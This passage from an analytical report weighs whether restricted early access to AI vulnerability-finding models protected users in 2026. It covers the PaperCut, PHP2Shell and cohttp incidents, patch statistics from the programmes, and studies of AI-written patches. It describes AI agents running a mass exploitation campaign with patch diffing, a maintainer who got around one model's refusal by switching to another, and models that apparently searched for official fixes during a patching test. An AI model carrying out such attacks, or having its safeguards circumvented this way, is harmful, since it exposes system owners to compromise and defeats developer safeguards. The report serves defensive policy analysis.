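Mandiant's mean would not clearly show whether staged release is protecting users or exposing them. A flaw that defenders fix before any attack never enters the data. If defenders cut a secret campaign from 90 days to 60, the mean rises. It also rises if early access leads to many new patches and attackers exploit some of the patched flaws a month later.

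The figures for N-days alone are more useful, and they show that slow updaters were exposed to attacks well before 2026. Attackers first exploited 29% of the N-days from 2023 within a week of the patch. In a group of devices with a patching half-life of 30 days, 85% would still have been unpatched at the end of that week, compared with 9% for a half-life of two days. Those attackers built or obtained their exploits without a model like Mythos Preview, so restricting it would not have slowed them.

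These series also have no comparison group. Within eight months in 2026, defenders and attackers both got better models, disclosures doubled, and Google recorded more attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or to no one.

A better test would compare patched flaws found with restricted models to other patched flaws of the same severity in the same products. Researchers would follow both groups for the same length of time after each patch and record whether attackers exploited each flaw. Public records don't currently allow this comparison. Markovic reports that they have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and that cloud providers often fix such flaws without publishing a record. The models' developers could supply these labels for the flaws they report.

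## Reports of attacks and near misses in 2026

Averages cannot show whether early access protected anyone, but single incidents at least show who found a flaw, when users could get the fix, when attacks began, and sometimes which models each side used. Three incidents between August and October 2026 are dated well enough to put these events in order. They involve PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices; PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language that most websites run on; and cohttp, the OCaml library whose maintainer saw probes minutes after publishing a fix.

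| | PaperCut | PHP2Shell | cohttp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | Attackers | Researchers using AI | A finder using an Anthropic model |
| Public disclosure | 27 August, hours before the patch | 21 October, after leaks | 14 August, through the fix itself |
| Fix available to users | 27 August | 21 October | Late August |
| First known attack | Before the patch; AI campaign from 31 August | 17 October | Probes on 14 August |
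| Attackers' model | DeepSeek, in the AI campaign | Unknown | Unknown |
| Known damage | At least 440 servers | 24 firewalls and a US government-linked network | None |

### PaperCut: most known victims came after the patch

Attackers were exploiting flaws in PaperCut's software before any patch existed. PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026) records a first warning on 27 August and an emergency patch at 02:10 on 28 August, eastern Australian time (16:10 UTC on 27 August). *Behind the scenes*, an account by PaperCut's chief executive, begins at 9:42 on the morning of Thursday 27 August. If that is also Australian time, the company produced a patch in under 17 hours. NCSC (2026), the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, also concluded that attackers exploited the flaws before the updates were released.

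Few victims of these early attacks are known. Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw limited exploitation at two customers. A university's security team gave PaperCut the information it needed to reproduce the problem.

The mass attack began about four days after the patch. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, used AI on 31 August to develop exploits for the two flaws, tested them in a private lab and then sent hundreds of AI agents against real servers. The agents compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify. According to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026), the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first victim in just under four hours.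 The agents did nearly all the work, though a human apparently interrupted them a handful of times.

The attacker's agents used a DeepSeek model, which ran inside Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model carry out long tasks on a computer. Restricting Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra therefore did not delay this campaign. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best closed models in AISI's tests, but a DeepSeek model was enough for these flaws.

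The best evidence about how the attacker worked comes from a server the attacker had left open to the internet. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by Blackpoint, a security company that had contained one of the attacks, reports that files on the server included comparisons of patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut. The campaign is therefore a real example of the patch diffing that Anthropic and Epoch AI tested in laboratories. The attacker also had sources other than the patch. The files show a search for advisories and published research, and PaperCut had published detailed signs of intrusion on 30 August to help customers check their servers.

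Blackpoint found no new kind of attack in the files. The company thinks AI mattered most in reducing the human work of developing the exploit, sorting targets and trying again after failures. On 1 September the attacker's software was working through 517 targets, and a record from the same day groups 291 failures by cause. A person could have done this sorting, but it would have taken much longer.

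Attackers would probably have targeted unpatched PaperCut servers without AI too. Criminals linked to the Clop and LockBit ransomware groups exploited two known PaperCut flaws in 2023, before models could run a campaign like this. In 2026, AI most likely helped the attackers move faster and reach more organisations. At one point the agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports that the agents collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 victims but gained administrator rights over the whole Windows network at only 12. Of the victims, 204 were in education, probably because of who buys PaperCut. It is unclear whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to others, so the eventual harm could be much greater.

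Mandiant's method gives this case a negative time to exploit because the first attack came before the patch. But nearly all the known victims were compromised in a campaign that began four days after the patch, when most of them could have installed it or blocked outside access. That is very little time for a slow organisation. If the half-life of unpatched servers were 30 days, 91% would still have been unpatched when the campaign began, compared with 25% for a half-life of two days.

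Customers who tried to patch quickly also ran into problems. The emergency patches broke some customers' logins, and PaperCut fixed this in a third release on 1 September. That release also closed further routes that attackers were already using, so customers who had installed an earlier patch may not have been fully protected. The emergency versions had the same version number as the vulnerable ones, so the program's own security notice could not distinguish between them. Customers on version 23 or older got no patch and had to move to a newer version.

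PaperCut had told customers from the start to block access to their servers from the public internet, which took no testing and also protected old versions. By 10 September most customers had either blocked access or installed a patch, and reports of new break-ins had slowed considerably.

A restricted model could have helped here if a defender had used it to find the flaws before the first attackers did. After the first attacks, the customers needed someone to change a firewall rule or install an update within four days.

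### PHP2Shell: a race that defenders started

In the PHP case, defenders knew about the flaws first and used strong models to assess how dangerous they were. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the flaws were more than a decade old, in software used by some 70% of websites. Researchers had come across several bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem since 2024.

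AI models changed that assessment in 2026. The security company Wiz made its first discovery on 19 August with two general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and its own tool, according to a Wiz timeline that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces. Within two days Wiz had confirmed that an attacker without an account could take over sites built with Drupal or WordPress. Whittaker credits a team at the security company Calif with developing working exploits earlier in the year.

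Wiz reported its findings on 24 August. PHP's security team acknowledged them 28 days later, on 21 September, and released the patches on 21 October, 58 days after the report. PHP depends heavily on volunteers, and Whittaker notes that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

Shorter disclosure periods look risky for projects like PHP. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from 2027, the finder could have published on 23 September, two days after PHP began work on a coordinated fix. A shorter deadline might have made PHP respond sooner, but only if somebody had been free to do the work.

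Before the public release, the participants in the disclosure gave the fix to the largest hosting companies so that those companies could protect many sites at once. Whittaker concludes that the secrecy largely held. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a broken embargo and an emergency scramble. Both accounts fit the dates, because the secret lasted most of two months and then came out in the final days. Willison reports that a video sped up the development of proofs of concept, which spread more widely on 21 October.

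Some attackers started before the patch was released. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch, and Amazon reported some exploitation before the public disclosure. The decoy servers described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) received their first request resembling an exploit about 16 hours before the patch.

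Attempts rose sharply after the release, but very few succeeded. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, while officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts on its own sensors by 28 October. Two succeeded, both from the same address on the morning of 28 October.

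Amazon's report is therefore consistent with the absence of mass break-ins. The flaws were hard to exploit, so a few skilled attackers could use them early while most others sent requests that failed. Many of the easiest large targets had also received the fix in advance. However, the counts don't measure how often attacks succeed against vulnerable servers, because some sensors, including every decoy in the OffSeq study, cannot be exploited. The risk to a vulnerable server may have been much higher than two in 209,276.

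Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network with ties to the US government. Attacks like these don't break many websites at once, and the victims may not notice them for months.

Six weeks after the patch, the industry was still arguing about whether it had overreacted. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published on 3 December, Irei (2026) asks whether PHP2Shell was a real emergency or mass hysteria. The emergency was real for the organisations behind those firewalls, but the predicted mass attack did not come in the first days. Precautions also disrupted services. Some operators shut down their own websites and banks in Japan went offline, and nobody knows how many attacks those shutdowns prevented.

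The flaws still pose a danger. They affect PHP versions back to 5.4, but OffSeq lists full fixed releases only for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and corrected source code for 7.4 to 8.1, and many servers run older versions. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack, so even administrators who had updated promptly had to update again.

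PHP2Shell is a good test of the worry that defensive discovery can expose users to attacks. The flaws had done no known harm for over a decade, and attacks began within two months of Wiz's report. By Rescorla's reasoning, finding the flaws helped users if attackers were likely to find them anyway. Researchers had already noticed the underlying bugs in 2024, and more than one team worked out how to exploit them in 2026, which suggests that attackers were likely to do so too. Wiz's use of general models also suggests this, although a security company may get fewer refusals from those models than an attacker would.

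Nobody knows how the attackers of 17 October learned of the flaws, though the answer could settle the matter. Whittaker thinks they may have found the flaws independently or stolen the details. Independent discovery would mean that the patch came slightly too late, but if they stole the details, the disclosure process enabled the first attacks, and fewer people should have known about the flaws, or known for less time.

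Early access to the patch probably protected more people in October than early access to any model did. A hosting company that installs a fix before its release protects all its customers, even those who know nothing about PHP. This approach depends on a few companies running a large share of the servers. PaperCut's customers mostly run their own servers, so it would have required thousands of schools and offices to keep an unreleased patch secret.

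### cohttp: how much does a hint give away?

The cohttp case led some open-source developers to doubt that embargoes still work. Another part of Madhavapeddy's account is stronger evidence for this doubt than the ten-minute gap, which attracted most of the attention. Before publishing the fix, he gave an AI agent only a rough idea of where in the library to look. Cornelißen reports that the agent found several related problems and, in under a minute, built an exploit that worked on a local test server.

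If a hint is enough to find an exploit, keeping the details secret protects users much less than it used to. Madhavapeddy concluded that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) agrees that a rumour is enough for an AI agent to find an exploit, but he mostly quotes others, including Willison (2026), who thinks discovery is now too fast for current embargo practice and calls for new processes. None of the three argues for giving up coordination altogether.

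Hints about a flaw are hard to avoid. Cornelißen writes that a question on a mailing list or a conspicuous change in an abandoned branch of the code, for example, could give one away. Hints also helped earlier models. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, which Madhavapeddy cites, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their descriptions and 7% when it did not. Newer models appear to need much less detail.

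Madhavapeddy already knew that his hint was right, however, so the minute he measured doesn't include the time needed to find it. An attacker watching thousands of projects has to spend time and money on many changes and questions that lead nowhere, though cheap models make this less expensive.

It is much less certain that the fix caused the probes. Madhavapeddy took them as a sign that automated systems monitor public code, but routine scanning could also explain them. How likely that is depends on how often his server normally received such probes. If they arrived at random about once an hour, the chance of at least one in any given ten minutes would be 15%. If they arrived at random every ten minutes on average, it would be 63%.

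Logs from the weeks before the fix would supply that rate. Logs from other servers that run cohttp would also help, because an attacker who had read the fix would presumably try more than the maintainer's own website. Published accounts are somewhat skewed towards suspected attacks, since a maintainer who publishes a fix and sees nothing unusual has no reason to write about it. Someone could also have heard of the flaw before the fix was public, because the original report reached Madhavapeddy through a private Slack channel.

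Other cases make it plausible that someone reacted quickly to the cohttp fix, but they don't prove it. Cornelißen reports that the first attempted attack came nine hours after the advisory for a flaw in marimo and 20 hours after the advisory for one in Langflow, both in 2026. No public proof of concept existed for the marimo flaw. In both cases, attackers could learn what to look for from the advisory, whereas a watcher in the cohttp case would have had to recognise the fix within minutes.

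Embargoes can also fail without a leak, when someone else finds the same flaw independently. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the network program HAProxy, on the private security list for the Linux kernel. Two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. By April 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau said it was also getting duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, which had never happened before. If two people report the same flaw within a week, a third may well have found it without reporting it.

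Tarreau's account is the best direct evidence so far that the old estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered are too low for flaws found with AI, and it also supports shorter embargoes. But it gives no rate, and more reports would produce more duplicates even if the tools had stayed the same.

The PHP case shows that a long embargo can still be worthwhile. Dozens of people must have known about those flaws for weeks, yet the large hosting companies still got their head start. The difference from the cohttp case may lie in the flaws themselves, since secrecy helps most when a hint alone does not lead to a working exploit. An agent needed a minute to exploit cohttp, while most attackers failed with PHP2Shell even after the fix was public.

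Withholding technical details after a patch can also give administrators a little more time to install it. Searchlight Cyber discovered a serious flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and published an advisory on Friday 17 July 2026, as soon as the fix was released. It withheld the full account of its exploit so that administrators could patch over the weekend, then published it after others had released working exploits. By then, automatic updates had reached a significant share of sites, but millions were still vulnerable and attacks had begun.

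The cohttp case supports the proposals that maintainers keep fixes private until they ship, or at least ship them the same day. It also bears on who should get early access, because Madhavapeddy got around a model's refusal by switching to another model, and an attacker could have done the same.

### Google's November finding: a tool, not yet an attack

Public evidence that attackers are automating patch diffing grew in November. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google had found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them. Two months earlier, Google's researchers had said only that attackers might be using AI this way.

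The word "designed" describes the framework's purpose. It does not establish that the tool ever produced a working exploit or that anyone used it to break into a system. Laboratory results suggest that it could work for at least some patches, but they also show that such attempts can fail, as Epoch AI's did against Chrome.

In the PaperCut case, investigators could connect the attacker's files to real victims. Blackpoint traced an attack on a live server back to the machine that held the tools, and GreyNoise had been tracking the same internet address since early July. Without such a link, a framework is evidence only of what an attacker wants to do. That evidence is still useful to defenders because it means someone considered the gap between a patch's release and its installation profitable enough to build software for it.

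### Attackers who were caught

Most of what is known about the models attackers use comes from attackers' mistakes. Blackpoint could reconstruct the PaperCut campaign in detail because the attacker had left the server open. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed the session logs of another attacker who also relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, using it to look for flaws and try out exploits that others had published. This attacker had barely used Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly to check the connection, but there were some signs of work with Codex.

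Two careless attackers are too small a sample to show that attackers prefer DeepSeek and have been kept away from the strongest models. Someone who steals an account with vetted access and hides their tracks may leave no sign of the model on the victim's computer. The group that broke into 24 firewalls through PHP2Shell may have used any model or none. Mass campaigns are also easier to notice than quiet spying, so fast, noisy and opportunistic attacks are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

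The companies that report these incidents sell protection against them, which gives them a reason to stress the role of AI. The main facts of the PaperCut campaign are better supported than usual, because two companies investigated it and the vendor published its own dates. But both companies studied the same attacker and some of the same infrastructure, so their reports count as one case.

This kind of evidence is biased against early access, because a flaw fixed in time leaves no incident to report, while a break-in makes the news even if the programme delayed it by a year.

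In none of these incidents did a defender find a flaw with a restricted model and an attacker then build an exploit from the published fix and harm users who had not yet updated. That sequence would be the strongest evidence against early access. The PaperCut case involved the exploit and the victims, but attackers, not defenders, found the flaws. Defenders found the PHP flaws, but the first attacks came before the patch. The cohttp fix may have prompted probes, but there are no known victims. The BeyondTrust flaw, which attackers used within four days of its disclosure, comes closer because Google thinks AI discovered it. However, many AI models that can find such flaws are open to anyone, so the model may not have been a restricted one.

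## What the early-access programmes found and fixed

Incident reports don't include the flaws that defenders fixed in time, so the programmes' own records are the best place to look for the benefits of early access. They show a large rise in fixes to products whose makers had access to a restricted model. For the open-source projects that Anthropic itself scanned, they show thousands of reports but far fewer fixes. The published totals don't show how many devices installed the fixes.

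### Open-source findings, stage by stage

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic gave these figures for the ones the model considered most serious:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
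| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The first big loss came from a shortage of reviewers. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked only 28% of the serious candidates. Reviewers have to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. Of the candidates checked, 90.6% were real flaws, but the model had often overrated their severity, and only 62.4% were high or critical. At that rate, the 6,202 candidates would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

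Reporting was slow too, and another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Several maintainers had said they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down so they had more time to design patches. While a flaw goes unreported, attackers have no patch to study, but the defenders' head start runs down without protecting anyone.

Anthropic gives three reasons why it knew of patches for only 75 of the 530 reported flaws. It was still early in the 90-day disclosure period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. And the reports added to maintainers' workload, which was already too large.

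Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw may cover only flaws that had already been patched, as such averages normally do. If so, the typical wait will turn out to be longer, because 86% of the reported flaws were still unpatched.

Later figures cover flaws of every severity. The August column combines numbers from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*:

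| Stage | May to early June | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | – | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | – | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% in Anthropic's early figures to only 12% in November. When GLM-5.3 became available for download in late August, maintainers had patched 421 flaws, while outside firms had confirmed more than ten times as many. For most of these projects, the head start over open-weight models ended before the fixes were ready.

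Between late August and 2 November, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by 208, or about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need four years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws. Some may not need patching, because many reports went out unchecked. Anthropic's public ledger listed roughly 2,300 reported flaws in late August, so more than half of the reports were also probably less than 90 days old on 2 November.

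### VulnCheck's audit

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing since April and thinks the results fall far short of Anthropic's claims. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes. Garrity could also attribute 442 CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442.

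Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes the programme look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard shows 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck's own count of 442 CVEs also suggests that 217 is too low, because vendors usually publish a CVE together with a fix. The 37,966 findings are unchecked candidates, and maintainers have not seen most of them.

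The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reports 15 new fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over about the same period. Garrity had noticed in September that the two totals differed and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's record-keeping, but the lower total is weak evidence that fixing has stalled.

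Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates from two to about 1,670, which Garrity also cites, therefore does not confirm his point that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Flaws that someone else already knew about fall into other categories, including some of the 419 withdrawn entries. Garrity has better evidence in his September discovery that somebody had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

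VulnCheck is right to question Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of findings are real. The figure covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have checked, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rise from 91.4% in August is also hard to interpret, because confirmed findings grew by 1,433 while checked findings grew by only 1,368. This is possible only if Anthropic also revised some earlier results.

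The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence of the programme's value. Two of the 442 flaws were exploited, or 0.45%, which is between Google's rate for all flaws disclosed in 2026 (0.23%) and Rapid7's rate for serious flaws in 2025 (0.8%). With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 1.6%. VulnCheck takes the low figure as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but the figure would also be low if users had installed the fixes in time.

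The two exploited flaws may be more informative than the percentage. According to The Hacker News, one is in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and the other is in Rejetto HTTP File Server. If a restricted model found either flaw and attackers first used it after the fix came out, that could be the harmful sequence missing from the August to October incidents. Anthropic's totals don't show the order of events, and they don't show which model found each flaw because they combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models.

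Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Anthropic sells the models, so both companies have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not responded to questions about the audit when Infosecurity Magazine published the article.

### The work left to maintainers

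VulnCheck's strongest criticism concerns the burden on maintainers. On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets open-source projects request a scan and check the results themselves. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. These maintainers don't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but they have to do the checking as well as write the fixes.

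Many of those reports described the same flaws. In November, Anthropic's count of reports sent directly to maintainers fell from October's figure to 3,225 because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had already received many of the reports it removed from the count.

The curl project shows how much checking one small team may have to do. In May its maintainers spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview, and one was a vulnerability, of low severity. By November Anthropic had sent curl 45 reports. Of the 34 that Stenberg had discussed publicly, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were confirmed as low severity and nine were still pending. Experts have reviewed curl's code for years, so projects that have been examined less closely may benefit more from a scan.

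Exaggerated severity ratings make it harder to decide what to fix first. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. The real difference may be larger, because maintainers usually publish a rating only when they consider a flaw worth an advisory.

Large companies face the same problem, though they have more staff. The identity-management company Okta scanned hundreds of its code repositories with Mythos and OpenAI's cyber model, using four procedures. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the company accepted duplicates, possibly more false alarms and a heavier checking workload in order to find more kinds of flaws.

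Most of the funding Anthropic has announced is credit for using its models, though it also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when Glasswing began. Maintainers can use the credits to help draft patches, but not to pay a second person to review them.

### Partners' own software

Most of the flaws Glasswing found are not in the ledger because they were in the partners' own products and systems. The Hacker News reports that, according to Anthropic in October, the programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Open-source scans found another 5,500 between April and October. These 5,500 correspond to the confirmed flaws on the dashboard, which reached 6,009 in November. Of all the verified flaws, more than 33,000 were of high or critical severity.

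The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either claim. The survey total is larger than the 93,450 CVEs that VulnCheck counted worldwide in 2026 up to early November, so most of the partners' flaws probably have no public record of their own, although one CVE sometimes covers several flaws.

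Many of the bugs were probably in systems that only the partner runs. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. When a company fixes its own servers, customers don't have to install anything, and attackers don't get a patch to compare with the old version. Early access helps most clearly in these cases because the fix creates almost no patch gap.

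Software that customers run themselves also received many more fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older public model. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft expected its monthly batches of patches to keep growing, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

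Anthropic presented these examples as signs that patched software was reaching users much more quickly. They show that vendors were finding and fixing more flaws, but not that users installed updates any sooner. Firefox updates itself, so most of its users probably got the 271 fixes within weeks. Companies often have to schedule downtime before updating a firewall, and a release with five times as many patches doesn't shorten that wait. The large datasets on organisations' patching end in 2025, when the median time to patch was rising.

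Companies can also fix many flaws with publicly available models. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this went faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. For ordinary flaws, having people available to make the fix may therefore matter more than having the strongest model.

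### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme sends maintainers patches as well as reports. In the first week, engineers from Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects with GPT-5.5-Cyber and found hundreds of bugs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes, 37 of which maintainers had already accepted, and 51 public reports, 19 of which were already resolved. Within hours, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python web library, had fixed all eight issues reported to them.

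The programme has since grown to 72 codebases. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gave these totals in early November:

| Stage | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch accepted by maintainers | 472 | 23% |
| Still waiting for a patch | 1,376 | 67% |

Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the patches written, and the rest were still open. The main shortage is therefore of patches, even in a programme that pays engineers to write them. Trail of Bits quoted one maintainer who praised the findings but expected to take a while to get through them all.

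OpenAI's 23% acceptance rate is nearly twice the 12% in Anthropic's open-source figures, but the two figures measure different things. The projects in OpenAI's programme applied to take part, and each gets an engineer for a week. Some of the accepted changes improve tests or tools rather than fix vulnerabilities. The comparison still suggests that expert help gets more flaws fixed than reports alone.

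OpenAI also searched major products itself. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 34 confirmed vulnerabilities in the operating system FreeBSD and more than ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari browser, found in about a week of work. OpenAI also found five flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and developers fixed three within days of the mistake entering the code. New Chrome code normally takes weeks to reach most users, so these three fixes may have exposed nobody to attack, because no widely used version would have contained the flaws.

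One Firefox fix offers rare evidence that a patch blocked working attacks. OpenAI found the flaw with GPT-5.5 during safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers demonstrate attacks on popular software. According to OpenAI, five of the six registered Firefox entrants withdrew because of the patch, and nobody successfully attacked Firefox at the contest.

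If those five entries all relied on the same flaw, it was much easier to find than the old rediscovery rates suggest. That would be a strong reason to fix it before criminals found it. However, this explanation for the withdrawals comes from OpenAI, and researchers competing for prizes are not a representative sample of attackers.

### How good are AI-written patches?

Maintainers could catch up sooner if models both found the flaws and wrote the fixes. The software company 1Password tested this on six vulnerabilities in programs including Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose serious flaws that were too new for the models to have seen in training and whose official fixes had changed several files, functions or code paths.

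In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 work in three ways. A model either wrote one patch and stopped, improved its patch with feedback from a checking tool, or explored the code freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, including how accurately they described the flaw. Both models had the looser safeguards that their developers give vetted defenders.

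The models wrote 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix, and graded the rest:

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other problems | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program works | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the share of clean fixes rose to just 31% when the models had only verified guidance, and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the fix. A maintainer who passes a mistaken report to a model is therefore likely to get a bad patch, which is a problem for projects that receive many unchecked reports.

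Even the patches that passed were often fragile. More than a third of them blocked the route to a dangerous function but left the function in place. In one program, both models often filtered certain characters out of users' input, when a proper fix would have replaced the unsafe component that processed it. An attacker might still reach that component with a different input.

The exact percentages are unreliable because the two tested models also graded the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, points to limits that the paper itself reports. The models' grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, 248 patches repeated a known bug, but the graders caught it in only 24, so counting the rest would make the models' results look worse.

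The Linux maintainers had made that mistake themselves in their first fix and corrected it in the next change. The study has no human comparison, so we don't know how often skilled people fail on the same six flaws and can't tell how far behind them the models are.

The six flaws were also harder to fix than most. Most security fixes in Li and Paxson's data were short, while 1Password chose fixes spread across a program. 1Password also kept the models' default settings and limited their costs, and has since acknowledged feedback that these limits may have hurt their performance. The study did not test Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model that might do better.

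Other tests also found high failure rates. giovannigatti (2026) tested five models on 20 real vulnerabilities, and the best model fixed half. *SoK* (2026) reviews a US government competition for automatic bug-fixing systems. Manual review found errors in 20 of 53 patches from one system and 26 of 57 from another, although all of these patches had passed every automatic check. Most of the competitors' own systems did better, especially those that tested a patch against several attacks, but wrong patches were still common.

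These failure rates apply to patches before expert review, so they don't measure how many bad fixes reached users through Glasswing or Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits engineers check fixes before submitting them, and maintainers can reject them. Drafting patches with a model cost 1Password less than $3 per attempt, including automatic checks. But it hasn't cleared the backlog because, given these failure rates, someone who knows the code still has to decide whether each patch is right.

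### When a fix reveals a flaw without closing it

A developer usually tests a security fix with the proof of concept that came with the report. If the program no longer crashes, the fix seems to work. But there may be several ways to reach the same flaw, and the proof of concept uses only one. If the fix blocks only that one, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what the developers were worried about, then look for another way to reach the flaw.

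AI-written patches often stop the original attack but fail against a later attack on the same vulnerability. In *P2Patch* (2026), a study of automatic repair, 41% of runs produced a patch with this weakness. The researchers found these failures by having the system keep attacking its own patches, whereas a developer who stopped after the first successful test would have accepted all of the faulty patches.

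People write incomplete fixes too. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines open-source vulnerabilities that needed several patches, including one whose complete fix came 18 days late. It attributes many of the incomplete fixes to the difficulty of understanding both the flaw and the surrounding software. Volunteers working through hundreds of reports have less time to build that understanding.

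With a complete fix, a device is safe once it has the update. With an incomplete one, every device stays vulnerable until a second patch arrives, however quickly its owner installed the first. Suppose an attacker finds the remaining route on the day of the first patch, and the complete fix follows 18 days later:

| Half-life | Exposure with a complete fix | Exposure with an incomplete fix |
|---|---|---|
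| 2 days | 2.9 days | 20.9 days |
| 30 days | 43.3 days | 61.3 days |

Exposure rises sevenfold for fast updaters and by less than half for slow ones. Bad fixes therefore undo the most protection for the users who otherwise gain most from early access. Owners may also stop taking other precautions, such as blocking outside access, because they believe the update has made them safe.

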